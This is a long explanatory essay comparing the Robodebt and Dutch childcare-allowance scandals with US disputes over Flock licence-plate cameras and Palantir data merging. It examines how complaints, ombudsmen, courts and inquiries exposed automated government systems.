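Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings recipients declared with the annual totals employers gave the tax office. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) into the scheme. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) explains that from 2015 the department treated the employer's total as sufficient proof of a debt. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the department spread the total evenly across the period the employer had named, often a whole financial year. The online version used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and by late 2016 it was sending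 20,000 letters a week.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit. Averaging spreads the year's A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully declared no earnings while on benefit, but now appears to have hidden A$13,000. The resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. The table uses a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

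| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435 for a person who owed nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, though it occasionally errs in the recipient's favour. Under the same rules, someone on benefit all year who earns A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 each time, but averaging gives them A$100 a fortnight, which is exempt. But people who move between work and benefit often have large earnings in some months and none in others, and this pattern produces false debts. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, found that almost nobody in the government's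 data had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, an official guide to the Commission's findings. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be lawful. Officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal they sent to Cabinet.

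Recipients had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people never responded, and many letters probably went to old addresses. Even recipients who logged on and confirmed the annual total because it was correct received no warning that the department would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people.

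### The complaints and the government's counter-attack

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, raised concerns inside the department in early 2016. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, took constituents' cases to the Ombudsman and ministers later that year. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining why averaging gave wrong results. Newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people who first learned of their debts from a debt collector.

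One popular criticism was inaccurate. The department had said that about 80% of its initial letters led to a debt, and critics took this to mean that 20% of the letters were errors. Officials could reasonably object that a letter asking someone to explain a mismatch is not itself a false debt. But the more serious errors were among the 80%, since most of those debts rested on averaging, so the critics had, if anything, underestimated the problem.

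Tudge's department improved the scheme by adding a manual step before averaging and suspending averaging for some unfinished reviews between February and August 2017. But it did not abandon averaging, and it still required recipients to disprove their debts. The Commission found that Tudge wanted to improve the system but also to repair its image and avoid scrutiny of these two features. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

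His office also targeted critics. The New Daily's *‘Shut this story down’* (2023) reported testimony from Rachelle Miller, his former media adviser, that Tudge asked for the files of recipients who had appeared in news stories, and that some journalists received selected details from them. According to the Australian news site Crikey, she also told the Commission that she placed stories with "friendly", "right-wing" outlets to counter what she called left-wing coverage. The minister's office thus treated complaints about wrong sums as a partisan dispute.

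One of the people exposed was Andie Fox, who had written a newspaper opinion piece about her debt. The government gave her personal details to a journalist, who published an article questioning her account. The Guardian reported that the minister's office had also mistakenly sent the journalist internal briefings with further details of her relationships and tax history. Miller testified that after one such release "there were less people speaking out in the media, which was the intention", according to a passage from the Commission's report reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices.

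Tudge said that, in hindsight, the department rather than his office should have released the information to correct the record. The Commission found that he abused his power by using recipients' information to discourage criticism, and that the abuse was worse because many of those recipients depended heavily on him. Releasing the information also did lasting damage to oversight, because anyone considering a public complaint now had reason to expect the government to publish their file.

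### The officials who misled the Ombudsman

As fire-alarm oversight requires, the early complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to open an investigation in early 2017, which covered whether the scheme was lawful. Officials then prevented him from finding out. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, withheld the 2014 legal advice when his office first asked for it. When his staff pressed, her department sent it with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

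The officials under investigation also helped write the findings. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes testimony from McNamara, a Human Services official, who agreed that one of the edits made a sentence less scathing. He called such input "quite normal" and noted that the Ombudsman could reject it. He had also boasted in a job application that he "shaped" the report.

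The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, found many technical faults but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For more than two years, ministers cited it to journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was lawful. A complaint may therefore do harm if the overseer who investigates it can't get the facts, because the government can use the resulting clearance against later complaints. Officials repeated the tactic in 2019, when the head of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a passage on legality from a follow-up report.

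Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected that recipient's case and did not appeal, but it kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants couldn't cite them. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had the firm finalise its draft advice and did not act on it.

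### The court cases and the inquiry

Two women ended the practice by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. Officials took five weeks to tell their minister. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis. Amato's case settled soon afterwards, and the court declared that averaged tax data was not enough to establish a debt.

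Recipients began a class action on the day of that announcement. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts worth A$1.751 billion. If the government had stopped averaging at the end of January 2017, it might have spared around 280,000 of these people (381,000 less the 99,404 already affected). That is a rough upper estimate, because it doesn't subtract people whose debts came from the manual version of the scheme in 2015 and 2016.

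A full inquiry began only after the Liberal-National Coalition, which had introduced Robodebt, lost the May 2022 election to Labor. The new government set up the royal commission that August. The commission heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 documents, and reported on 7 July 2023.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and algorithms open to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. Progress on the law was slow, and the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a framework on automated decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026).

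That month the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people the royal commission had referred to it. NACC (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled Social Services officials while preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that neither case went to prosecutors because key admissions are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

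### What the Dutch tax office did to parents

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards childcare, which the Tax Administration pays in advance and checks later. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, is the main account of what went wrong. It traces the problem to the 2005 law on benefits. The state's legal advisers had recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The government refused because it wanted the benefits service to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without it.

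Officials then interpreted the law strictly. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and a parent who had not paid that share in full could lose the entire allowance. Suppose a family's childcare costs €11,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents pay €800 of the remaining €1,000. If officials recovered the allowance in proportion to the unpaid part of the bill, the parents would owe about €180 (€10,000 × 200 / 11,000). Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, they would owe the full €10,000.

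A parent whom officials judged guilty of intent or gross negligence could not get a personal payment plan and had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or about €417 a month in this example. Officials often applied that label to people who had only been late to report that their childcare had ended. If parents couldn't pay, the Tax Administration could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. Uijlenbroek (2020), who headed the Tax Administration from 2017 to 2020, acknowledged to the committee in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

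Pressure to find fraud rose in 2013, after newspapers reported that a Bulgarian gang had claimed Dutch benefits using false addresses. The benefits service received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by reducing wrongful payments. A special team pursued childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, and officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents before investigating any of them individually.

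The service also used a self-learning risk model, trained on past correct and incorrect applications, to select claims for staff to check by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the use of applicants' nationality in the model had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The authority later fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million.

Software therefore played different roles in the two scandals. Robodebt's error was in the calculation itself, while the Dutch model selected people for checking. A harsh law and suspicious officials then turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. The group investigations of childcare agencies did not depend on the model. An audit of the Dutch algorithm might have exposed the discrimination, but it would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

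### How the Dutch case came to light

In August 2013 officials told the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that reclaiming the whole allowance seemed a very heavy penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. Letters from affected parents reached him that December and the following June. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose allowances the Tax Administration had stopped as a group, and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. Unlike his Australian counterpart, he reached the right conclusion, but the government treated the affair as an isolated case that officials were already putting right.

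Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party, kept pressing the government. They worked alongside reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, whose stories prompted parliamentary questions, and the answers led to more stories. The committee found that the government repeatedly gave parliament late, incomplete and incorrect information. Officials had also withheld documents by stretching a rule that protects civil servants' personal policy views.

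In March 2019 Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible, began to doubt that the 232 families were an isolated case. That summer he still agreed to keep forcibly collecting debts from parents in similar investigations, and he stopped only when parliament insisted in early November.

On 23 October the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing approach after upholding it for years. Three weeks later an advisory committee found that the group investigation had involved "institutional bias". In March 2020 government auditors confirmed that the problems went well beyond that investigation.

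In July 2020 parliament set up its own committee, which questioned ministers and senior officials under oath and reported on 17 December. It found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the Tax Administration. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Its *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), a letter to parliament, came with a decision to pay each affected parent a flat €30,000 in compensation.

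### Cross-party and partisan routes to an inquiry

Three of the eight members of the Dutch committee, including its chair, Chris van Dam, came from governing parties, according to the list in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020). When parliament debated the report, Klaas Dijkhoff of the VVD, the prime minister's party, thanked the committee and accepted its conclusions, according to the Tweede Kamer record. No large party could easily use the affair against the others. Asscher led the Labour Party, which was by then in opposition, and parliament as a whole had passed the law.

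In Australia, one side of politics had run the scheme and the other ordered the inquiry. Scott Morrison, who had approved the original proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister, told parliament in 2023 that the government's use of the report was a "political lynching". His opponents did use the report, and in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, the Labor minister responsible, read out passages about Morrison and Tudge with their page numbers. But Holmes, the commissioner, wrote that anti-welfare rhetoric was not confined to one side of politics.

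The anti-corruption report confirmed that officials had deceived colleagues and the Ombudsman but found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct, so both sides could cite it. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that it also cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The royal commission thought he should have asked more questions as a minister, and a finding on corruption does not settle that. Still, two independent bodies disagreed about the most prominent politician in the affair, so Australians who suspected the royal commission's motives now have a better argument than they did in 2023.

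| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Officials warned about the method | Late 2014 | August 2013 |
| Complaints from outside reached the minister | December 2016 | December 2013 |
| Ombudsman reported | April 2017 | August 2017 |
| Court ruled against the method | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Full inquiry reported | July 2023 | December 2020 |
| People harmed | About 381,000 refunded | About 26,000 families, on an early estimate |

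A full inquiry was completed six and a half years after the first complaints to a minister in Australia, and seven years after them in the Netherlands. The Dutch cross-party route was faster only once courts had rejected the method, taking 14 months against nearly four years in Australia. Before that, Dutch parents waited almost six years for a court to change course, twice as long as Australians did. There was no cross-party pressure for most of that time, and Omtzigt and Leijten can't be faulted for the years before they took up the case.

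Australia's later delay postponed the explanation and the public finding that officials had misled the Ombudsman. It also meant that the people who designed the scheme would never be questioned by a government of their own party. The delay did not add false debts, because the government had already agreed in 2020 to refund the money.

The Dutch response had limits too. The committee finished in under six months, but its terms of reference left out the blacklists and the risk profiles based on nationality. The political consequences were also small. The VVD remained the largest party in the election two months after the cabinet resigned, and the same four parties formed the next government.

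Two cases are too few to show that cross-party inquiries work better. Coalition government may explain part of the difference, since a Dutch MP risks less by embarrassing a minister from another governing party than an Australian MP risks by attacking a colleague. It is safer to conclude that a cross-party inquiry is harder to dismiss. A country can also provide for such inquiries in advance, for example by letting a minority of legislators order one, so that victims don't have to wait for a change of government.

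### How much public complaint achieved

Complaints exposed both scandals but did not directly end either. In Australia, lawsuits ended Robodebt. Human Services had continued the scheme despite newspaper coverage, tribunal rulings, and pressure from charities and a Senate committee. It changed course only when it faced a Federal Court judgment and its own top lawyer's advice that it would lose. Complaints contributed to the lawsuits by showing advocates and lawyers that thousands of people had the same problem.

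Dutch courts contributed to the problem until October 2019, and the Ombudsman's accurate report wasn't enough to fix it. Press reporting and parliamentary questions together deserve more of the credit, at least for halting forced collection and securing compensation. It is unclear whether they also influenced the Council of State. Its judges changed their position while the affair was in the news, but ministers had also moved towards proportionate recovery by then.

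Auditors did little to stop either practice. The Australian audit office examined the scheme in early 2017, nearly three years before averaging ended, and the Dutch government's auditors began work only in September 2019, when they helped measure the damage. Warnings from staff achieved little in Australia. Taylor wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017, and a whistleblower also raised concerns, but the Commission found that Campbell did not engage with either. Inquiries that could compel documents and testimony revealed far more.

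In both countries, complaints were useful when they were tied to evidence. A claimant's payslips could show within minutes that income averaging was wrong, whereas a general accusation of a cover-up, though true in Australia, gave an investigator nothing specific to check.

### Whether the two cases are typical

In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and Harry Warne of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab documented 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, which played a part in about half the cases. Civil society protest, critical reporting and legal action were also recurring reasons, often in combination.

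These two scandals ended in a fairly typical way, since outside criticism and legal challenges often accompany a cancellation. Their scale and the officials' resistance were unusual. In a more ordinary case, an agency buys a prediction tool, finds that it performs poorly and drops it before many people notice. Public anger may matter less in such cases, although officials who say that a system was ineffective may also be trying to avoid admitting that critics were right.

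The study can't show how often complaint succeeds, because it includes only systems that governments stopped. Suppose protest accompanied 40% of cancelled systems. If it also accompanied 40% of equally faulty systems that are still running, protest would make no difference. If it accompanied only 10% of them, it would look much more effective. Nobody has counted the second group, and the Australian case suggests why that would be difficult. Until late 2019, a researcher looking for faulty systems would have seen Robodebt as a working system that an ombudsman had cleared.

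## Police cameras and federal data merging in the United States

Americans who object to police licence-plate cameras have often needed only a majority on a town council to end their use, whereas ending Australia's Robodebt scheme took a Federal Court case. Most of their anger has been directed at Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, and in 2025 and 2026 it came from both left and right. Both sides were also angry at Palantir, whose software federal agencies use to search and combine their records. More than 200 cities and counties have dropped Flock, while federal agencies still use Palantir. This may be because shared distrust brings change where an elected body holds the contract and can vote to end it.

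### What the cameras record and who can search it

Flock's cameras photograph the backs of passing cars. Software reads the number plate and notes the car's colour, make, model and distinctive features such as bumper stickers, so police can look for a car without knowing its plate, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Interim Report* (2026). *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, put the network at more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and more than 20 billion scans a month. That is about 5,500 scans per camera per day. The public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported that the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, photographed one resident's car 475 times in four and a half months, or three or four times a day.

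A police department that uses Flock's license plate readers can search its own images and those of any department that shares with it, nationwide if both sides allow it. Flock says each customer alone decides what to share. But many city officials did not know until later how much they had shared, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Santa Cruz was one of several California cities whose images went into the national network, although state law forbids cities to share them with federal or out-of-state agencies.

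Flock also ran trial programmes with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied having federal contracts, and later said some company statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock says the trials are over and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no direct access. But local officers have entered "ICE" or "immigration" in search logs as their reason for a search. A city's settings control which departments can search its images, but do not control whether those departments search on behalf of another agency.

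### Misuse, false alerts and the police case

Some officers have used the cameras to track people they know. Milwaukee prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly looked up his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, entering "investigation" as the reason each time. According to Hawley's letter to Flock, the company's audit systems missed the searches, and a private citizen discovered them by looking up his own plate on a public website. Axios reported in *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* that an officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, searched for a former partner more than 40 times. Gioino (2026) writes in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* that by August 2026 the *Washington Post* had found more than 50 officers accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers.

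Fifty officers is a small number across more than 5,000 agencies, but it includes only those who were caught. Tempe, Arizona, audited its searches every month and found no misuse, though this is only modestly reassuring if officers can disguise personal searches by typing "investigation".

The cameras also make mistakes. A city inspector general found that Los Angeles police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen (The Record, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, 2026). Hawley's letter describes a Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail after investigators searched the network for a vehicle description and arrested the wrong owner. It also mentions a California police department that found 71% of its alerts were wrong.

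A fairly accurate system could produce that last figure. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 passing cars is stolen, and that the system flags all of these and also, by mistake, 1 in 4,000 of the others. Out of a million cars, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 250, so 71% of its alerts would be false. Because stolen cars are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones, so an officer needs to check the plate and the record before stopping anyone.

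Police defend the cameras by pointing to the crimes they help solve. Flock says its cameras helped with about a million investigations in a year and with finding about 10,000 missing people. These are the company's own numbers, and they don't show how many of the cases police would have solved anyway. The cameras helped police find the body of the man suspected of the shooting at Brown University in December 2025. Kirk Watson, the Democratic mayor of Austin, which had ended its Flock contract a year earlier, said in May 2026 that the technology could have helped officers catch three suspects in a shooting spree sooner.

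Alasdair Whitney, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, told a Senate hearing that police could keep most of these benefits under tighter rules. Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the institute's model law would usually require a warrant to search stored records of where a car has been. Whitney said "none of these restrictions" would stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car. His argument is strongest for live alerts. Tracing a suspect's car after a shooting requires searching stored images, and waiting for a warrant could delay police unless the law makes an exception for emergencies.

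### The cancellations

DeFlock, a campaign group that maps the cameras, counted about 100 cities that had deactivated cameras, rejected deals or cancelled contracts by August 2026, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, also includes counties and goes back to 2021. Its total reached 214, including 90 in August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

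Flock replies that new city partnerships outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, although Langley told NPR seven to one. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in the first eight months of the year. At ten to one, that would mean 1,650 new customers, about a third of all the communities Flock serves, so the company probably counts departures more narrowly than Secure Justice does. Flock has not said how many customers it gained.

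The early cancellations came mostly from liberal places. Flagstaff, Cambridge, Eugene and Santa Cruz, all college towns, were among at least 30 localities that had dropped or switched off their Flock cameras by February 2026. Residents there worried about President Trump's deportation campaign, and about Texas deputies who had searched the network for a woman who had an abortion. Flagstaff's police tried to save the system by keeping images for 14 days instead of 30 and sharing them with only two local agencies. The council ended the contract anyway because, the mayor said, residents had already lost trust in Flock.

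This first wave fits the partisan pattern in the polls, in which people distrust a system that serves a government they oppose. The later wave fits that pattern poorly, because conservative places turned against the cameras under a Republican president. On 26 August 2026 Tempe, where about 63% of voters back Democrats, switched off its cameras, and three hours later Cave Creek, a Republican-leaning town nearby, did the same. That month the council of Lago Vista, Texas, which Trump had won by 20 points, voted unanimously to end its contract. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said a citizen's drive to a Buc-ee's petrol station was none of the government's business, and several Florida sheriffs then cancelled their contracts.

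Left and right sometimes had different fears. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed to reports that federal agents had used the cameras to identify people at a gun show, in addition to the abortion search. But many of the arguments were the same. Cave Creek's officials objected that outside agencies could search the town's data and that nobody could guarantee residents' privacy once the data had left the town. A liberal councillor in Santa Cruz had made much the same complaint eight months earlier.

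Evidence of misuse probably changed some votes. In San Diego, several council members changed their positions around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026). The council voted unanimously in November to end the contract. In December, the president of Columbus City Council announced that the city would not renew its contract, citing misuse and broken public trust (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026). Cancellation was not automatic, though. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) contrasts Mountain View, California, whose council voted unanimously to leave Flock after discovering unauthorised access to its data, with Dunwoody, Georgia, which kept the cameras.

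Some opponents have acted without waiting for a vote. Residents around Atlanta have reportedly destroyed cameras, and somebody stole one from an intersection in Cave Creek. The town's crews took down the rest for safekeeping, and officials cited the theft as one reason for giving up the cameras. The organised campaign disowns such acts. Will Freeman, who runs DeFlock's map, says he encourages people to fight surveillance "legally and respectfully". Sabotage also gives overseers no information about whether a town audits its searches.

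### New rules or a new brand

Flock responded in August 2026 by making its misuse detection mandatory for all customers and cutting its default image storage from 30 days to a week in some places. It now requires officers to enter a case code before they search stored data. Mandatory detection might well have caught the Milwaukee officer, because 124 searches for one plate is an odd pattern whatever reason he typed. At the Norfolk driver's rate, police could see about 24 sightings in a week of stored images, compared with 104 in 30 days. That is still enough to work out where someone sleeps, works and worships, and the one-week limit is only a default. DeFlock rejected the changes, and the American Civil Liberties Union called them largely unsatisfying.

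New Hampshire's law is much stricter, letting police keep license plate data for only three minutes, according to the security blog Breached.company. Under that limit, police can still get alerts for stolen cars, but they can't build a history of everyone's movements.

Many places that dropped Flock kept using plate readers from other companies. Denver ended its Flock contract in February 2026 and signed a one-year deal with Axon, best known for police body cameras. Longmont, Colorado, also switched to a rival. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NPR that such cities were "just replacing one color of camera for another". Flock's Langley made a similar point, noting that Axon works with ICE.

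| Place | What followed Flock | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Longmont, Colorado | A rival supplier | The brand, at least |
| Denver | Axon, for one year | The brand, plus rules on storage and on sharing with federal authorities |
| Los Angeles | Negotiations with Flock continued | Any new contract needs public input and a Police Commission vote |
| Alexandria, Virginia | Rules for any future surveillance technology went to the council | The cameras went dark; the vice mayor denied planning a vendor switch |
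| Albany, California | The council rejected a Motorola contract with fewer cameras | The practice |
| Tempe, Arizona | The city said it would not seek a replacement | The practice |

*Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday* (Belmore, 2026) and *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) report the decisions in Alexandria and Albany. Guariglia is too harsh on Denver, since limits on storage and federal sharing address its residents' complaints. But written rules may not be enough. California's law did not keep Santa Cruz's images out of the national network, and the city found out only by checking. Denver will need to audit the searches on its Axon cameras to determine whether the practice has changed.

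The Los Angeles rule may matter more than any of the switches, because it applies to every supplier. Its origin is less clear than Hawley's letter implies. The letter links the police department's decision to leave Flock to the audit of false alerts, but the department said it objected to contract terms that gave Flock ownership of the data.

### States, Congress and the courts

On 28 August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The *Texas Tribune* was about to reveal that a state agency had quietly used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for them. On 31 August Florida's transport department barred plate readers of every brand from state highways.

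Congress has investigated police camera companies but has decided little. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened his investigation of Flock on 26 August. The following week he extended it to Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada (*Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors*, 2026). All four chief executives declined to testify at his hearing on 23 September. By then, House members from both parties had introduced at least four bills. One, from the Tennessee Republican Tim Burchett, would stop federal agencies from buying or running systems that track people by plate, face or body. Another, from the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, would tie some transport funds to state bans with a few exceptions.

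Lawmakers who agreed that the cameras were a problem proposed different remedies. Hawley's Senate bill would keep the cameras but cap storage at 10 days, make officers complete a written approval process before each search and have supervisors audit them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hawley, Sanders Bills Target Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead proposed ending federal use and funding of the cameras. Their bill is called the Ban Flock Act, according to Ludwig's *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (2026). Lawmakers had still not settled on an approach when two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 2 December, though EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the cameras, judged in *Watching the Watchers* that Congress was ready to act.

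Federal judges disagree as well. In January 2026 Judge Mark Davis dismissed the Norfolk case because the city's 176 cameras did not form an extensive enough network to breach the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. That autumn Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a search that a deputy had run because a car had a California plate. She called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). Flock expects a higher court to overturn her ruling, Constantin (2026) reported in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*. Davis's reasoning may help Flock less over time, because it depends on the size of the network and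 Flock's keeps growing.

### What the Palantir reports established

The second dispute began on 20 March 2025, when Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to eliminate "information silos", the barriers that keep one agency's records from another. On 30 May the *New York Times* reported that agencies were making more use of Palantir's software and that the company was central to merging federal data. The White House called this a way to increase efficiency and save taxpayers' money.

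Critics had warned that merged records could yield detailed portraits of individual Americans, and within days rumours went further than the *Times* report, claiming that Palantir was already building a surveillance database. The company called the article "blatantly untrue" and said that it never collects data to surveil Americans unlawfully. But Gizmodo's *Is MAGA Turning on Trump's Buddy Palantir?* points out that the newspaper had not accused it of that. Palantir has also said that it "is not building a master database", according to uPolitics' *Democrats Demand Palantir Provide Details On Trump Administration's Mega-Database Of Americans' Information*. The company could deny the rumour without addressing the narrower report that its software was making it easier for agencies to combine records.

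On 17 June 2025, ten Democrats in Congress wrote to Palantir, citing press reports that its staff were helping the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) build a "single, searchable database" of taxpayer records (Wyden and Ocasio-Cortez, 2025). The tax code lets officials see tax returns only for purposes that the law authorises. A database for tax collectors inside the IRS could be lawful under that rule, but opening it to immigration officers would generally not be. The Privacy Act of 1974 also requires agencies to publish how they use personal records and to sign an agreement before matching them with another agency's.

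The letter calls the project "brazenly illegal" but doesn't prove it. Its first question asks Palantir to list its federal contracts and describe the work under each. The letter does show that Palantir's software was widely used in the federal government. A Defense Department contract was worth $795 million and could grow to $1.3 billion, and the departments of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services used the company's Foundry software. These contracts don't show whose records the agencies merged, however.

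Court filings show that in 2025 ICE and the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, agreed on data sharing that could cover nearly 80 million patients. ICE uses a Palantir app called ELITE, which maps people it might deport and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the news site 404 Media. More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general sued over the data sharing. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed the agencies to share limited details, such as addresses, and only about immigrants without lawful status.

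The government then broke those limits. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that health officials sent ICE a file in January with data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. In July the states revealed that ICE had passed the larger file to Palantir. When they asked how officials had made sure that contractors deleted it, the government answered that the file had been sent over a Microsoft Teams chat and was no longer there. Removing a file from a chat doesn't remove downloaded copies, but Palantir told NPR, for a later version of the article, that it had purged the data.

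These filings prove that officials used health records for deportation and lost control of a very large file, but not that anyone has built one database of all Americans. ICE had given Palantir a file of exactly the kind that worried the company's critics. This undercuts a defence from Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, who said in April 2026 that the company had no data and that calling it a surveillance tool was like accusing Excel of being one.

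### Trump's allies and the plot claims

Some of the loudest criticism came from people who had supported Trump. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, said in June 2025 that "the MAGA base is not happy" about Palantir, according to Mediaite's *MAGA Influencers Sound the Alarm on Trump's Big Tech Database*. Asked how he would react if Democrats tried something similar, Bannon said his programme would probably open every show with it. His answer reflects partisan distrust, since he disliked the plan under Trump but would have fought it much harder under Democrats.

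Other critics on the right objected to the system no matter who was president. The podcaster Ian Carroll argued that every future government would use it against its own critics, since governments never give up a power. People who expect their party to lose an election some day have reason to fear a surveillance tool even while their party controls it, which may be why this dispute crossed party lines when opinions of AI regulation did not. This position is hard to maintain, though. The activist Laura Loomer attacked Palantir in 2023, but two years later she wanted the government to use its software against illegal immigrants in Los Angeles.

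Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel gave $15 million to a super PAC, an outside group that can spend without limit on elections, supporting JD Vance's 2022 Senate run. Vance, now vice president, told the podcaster Theo Von that the plan "does sound odd" and described it as a way to make information that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already held easier to access. Commentators on the right have since called him a "pawn" of the company. Vance's ties to Thiel are documented, and voters may reasonably ask about them. Bannon went well beyond those documented ties in May 2026, when he suggested that Vance, Thiel and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, were in bed with the Chinese Communist Party.

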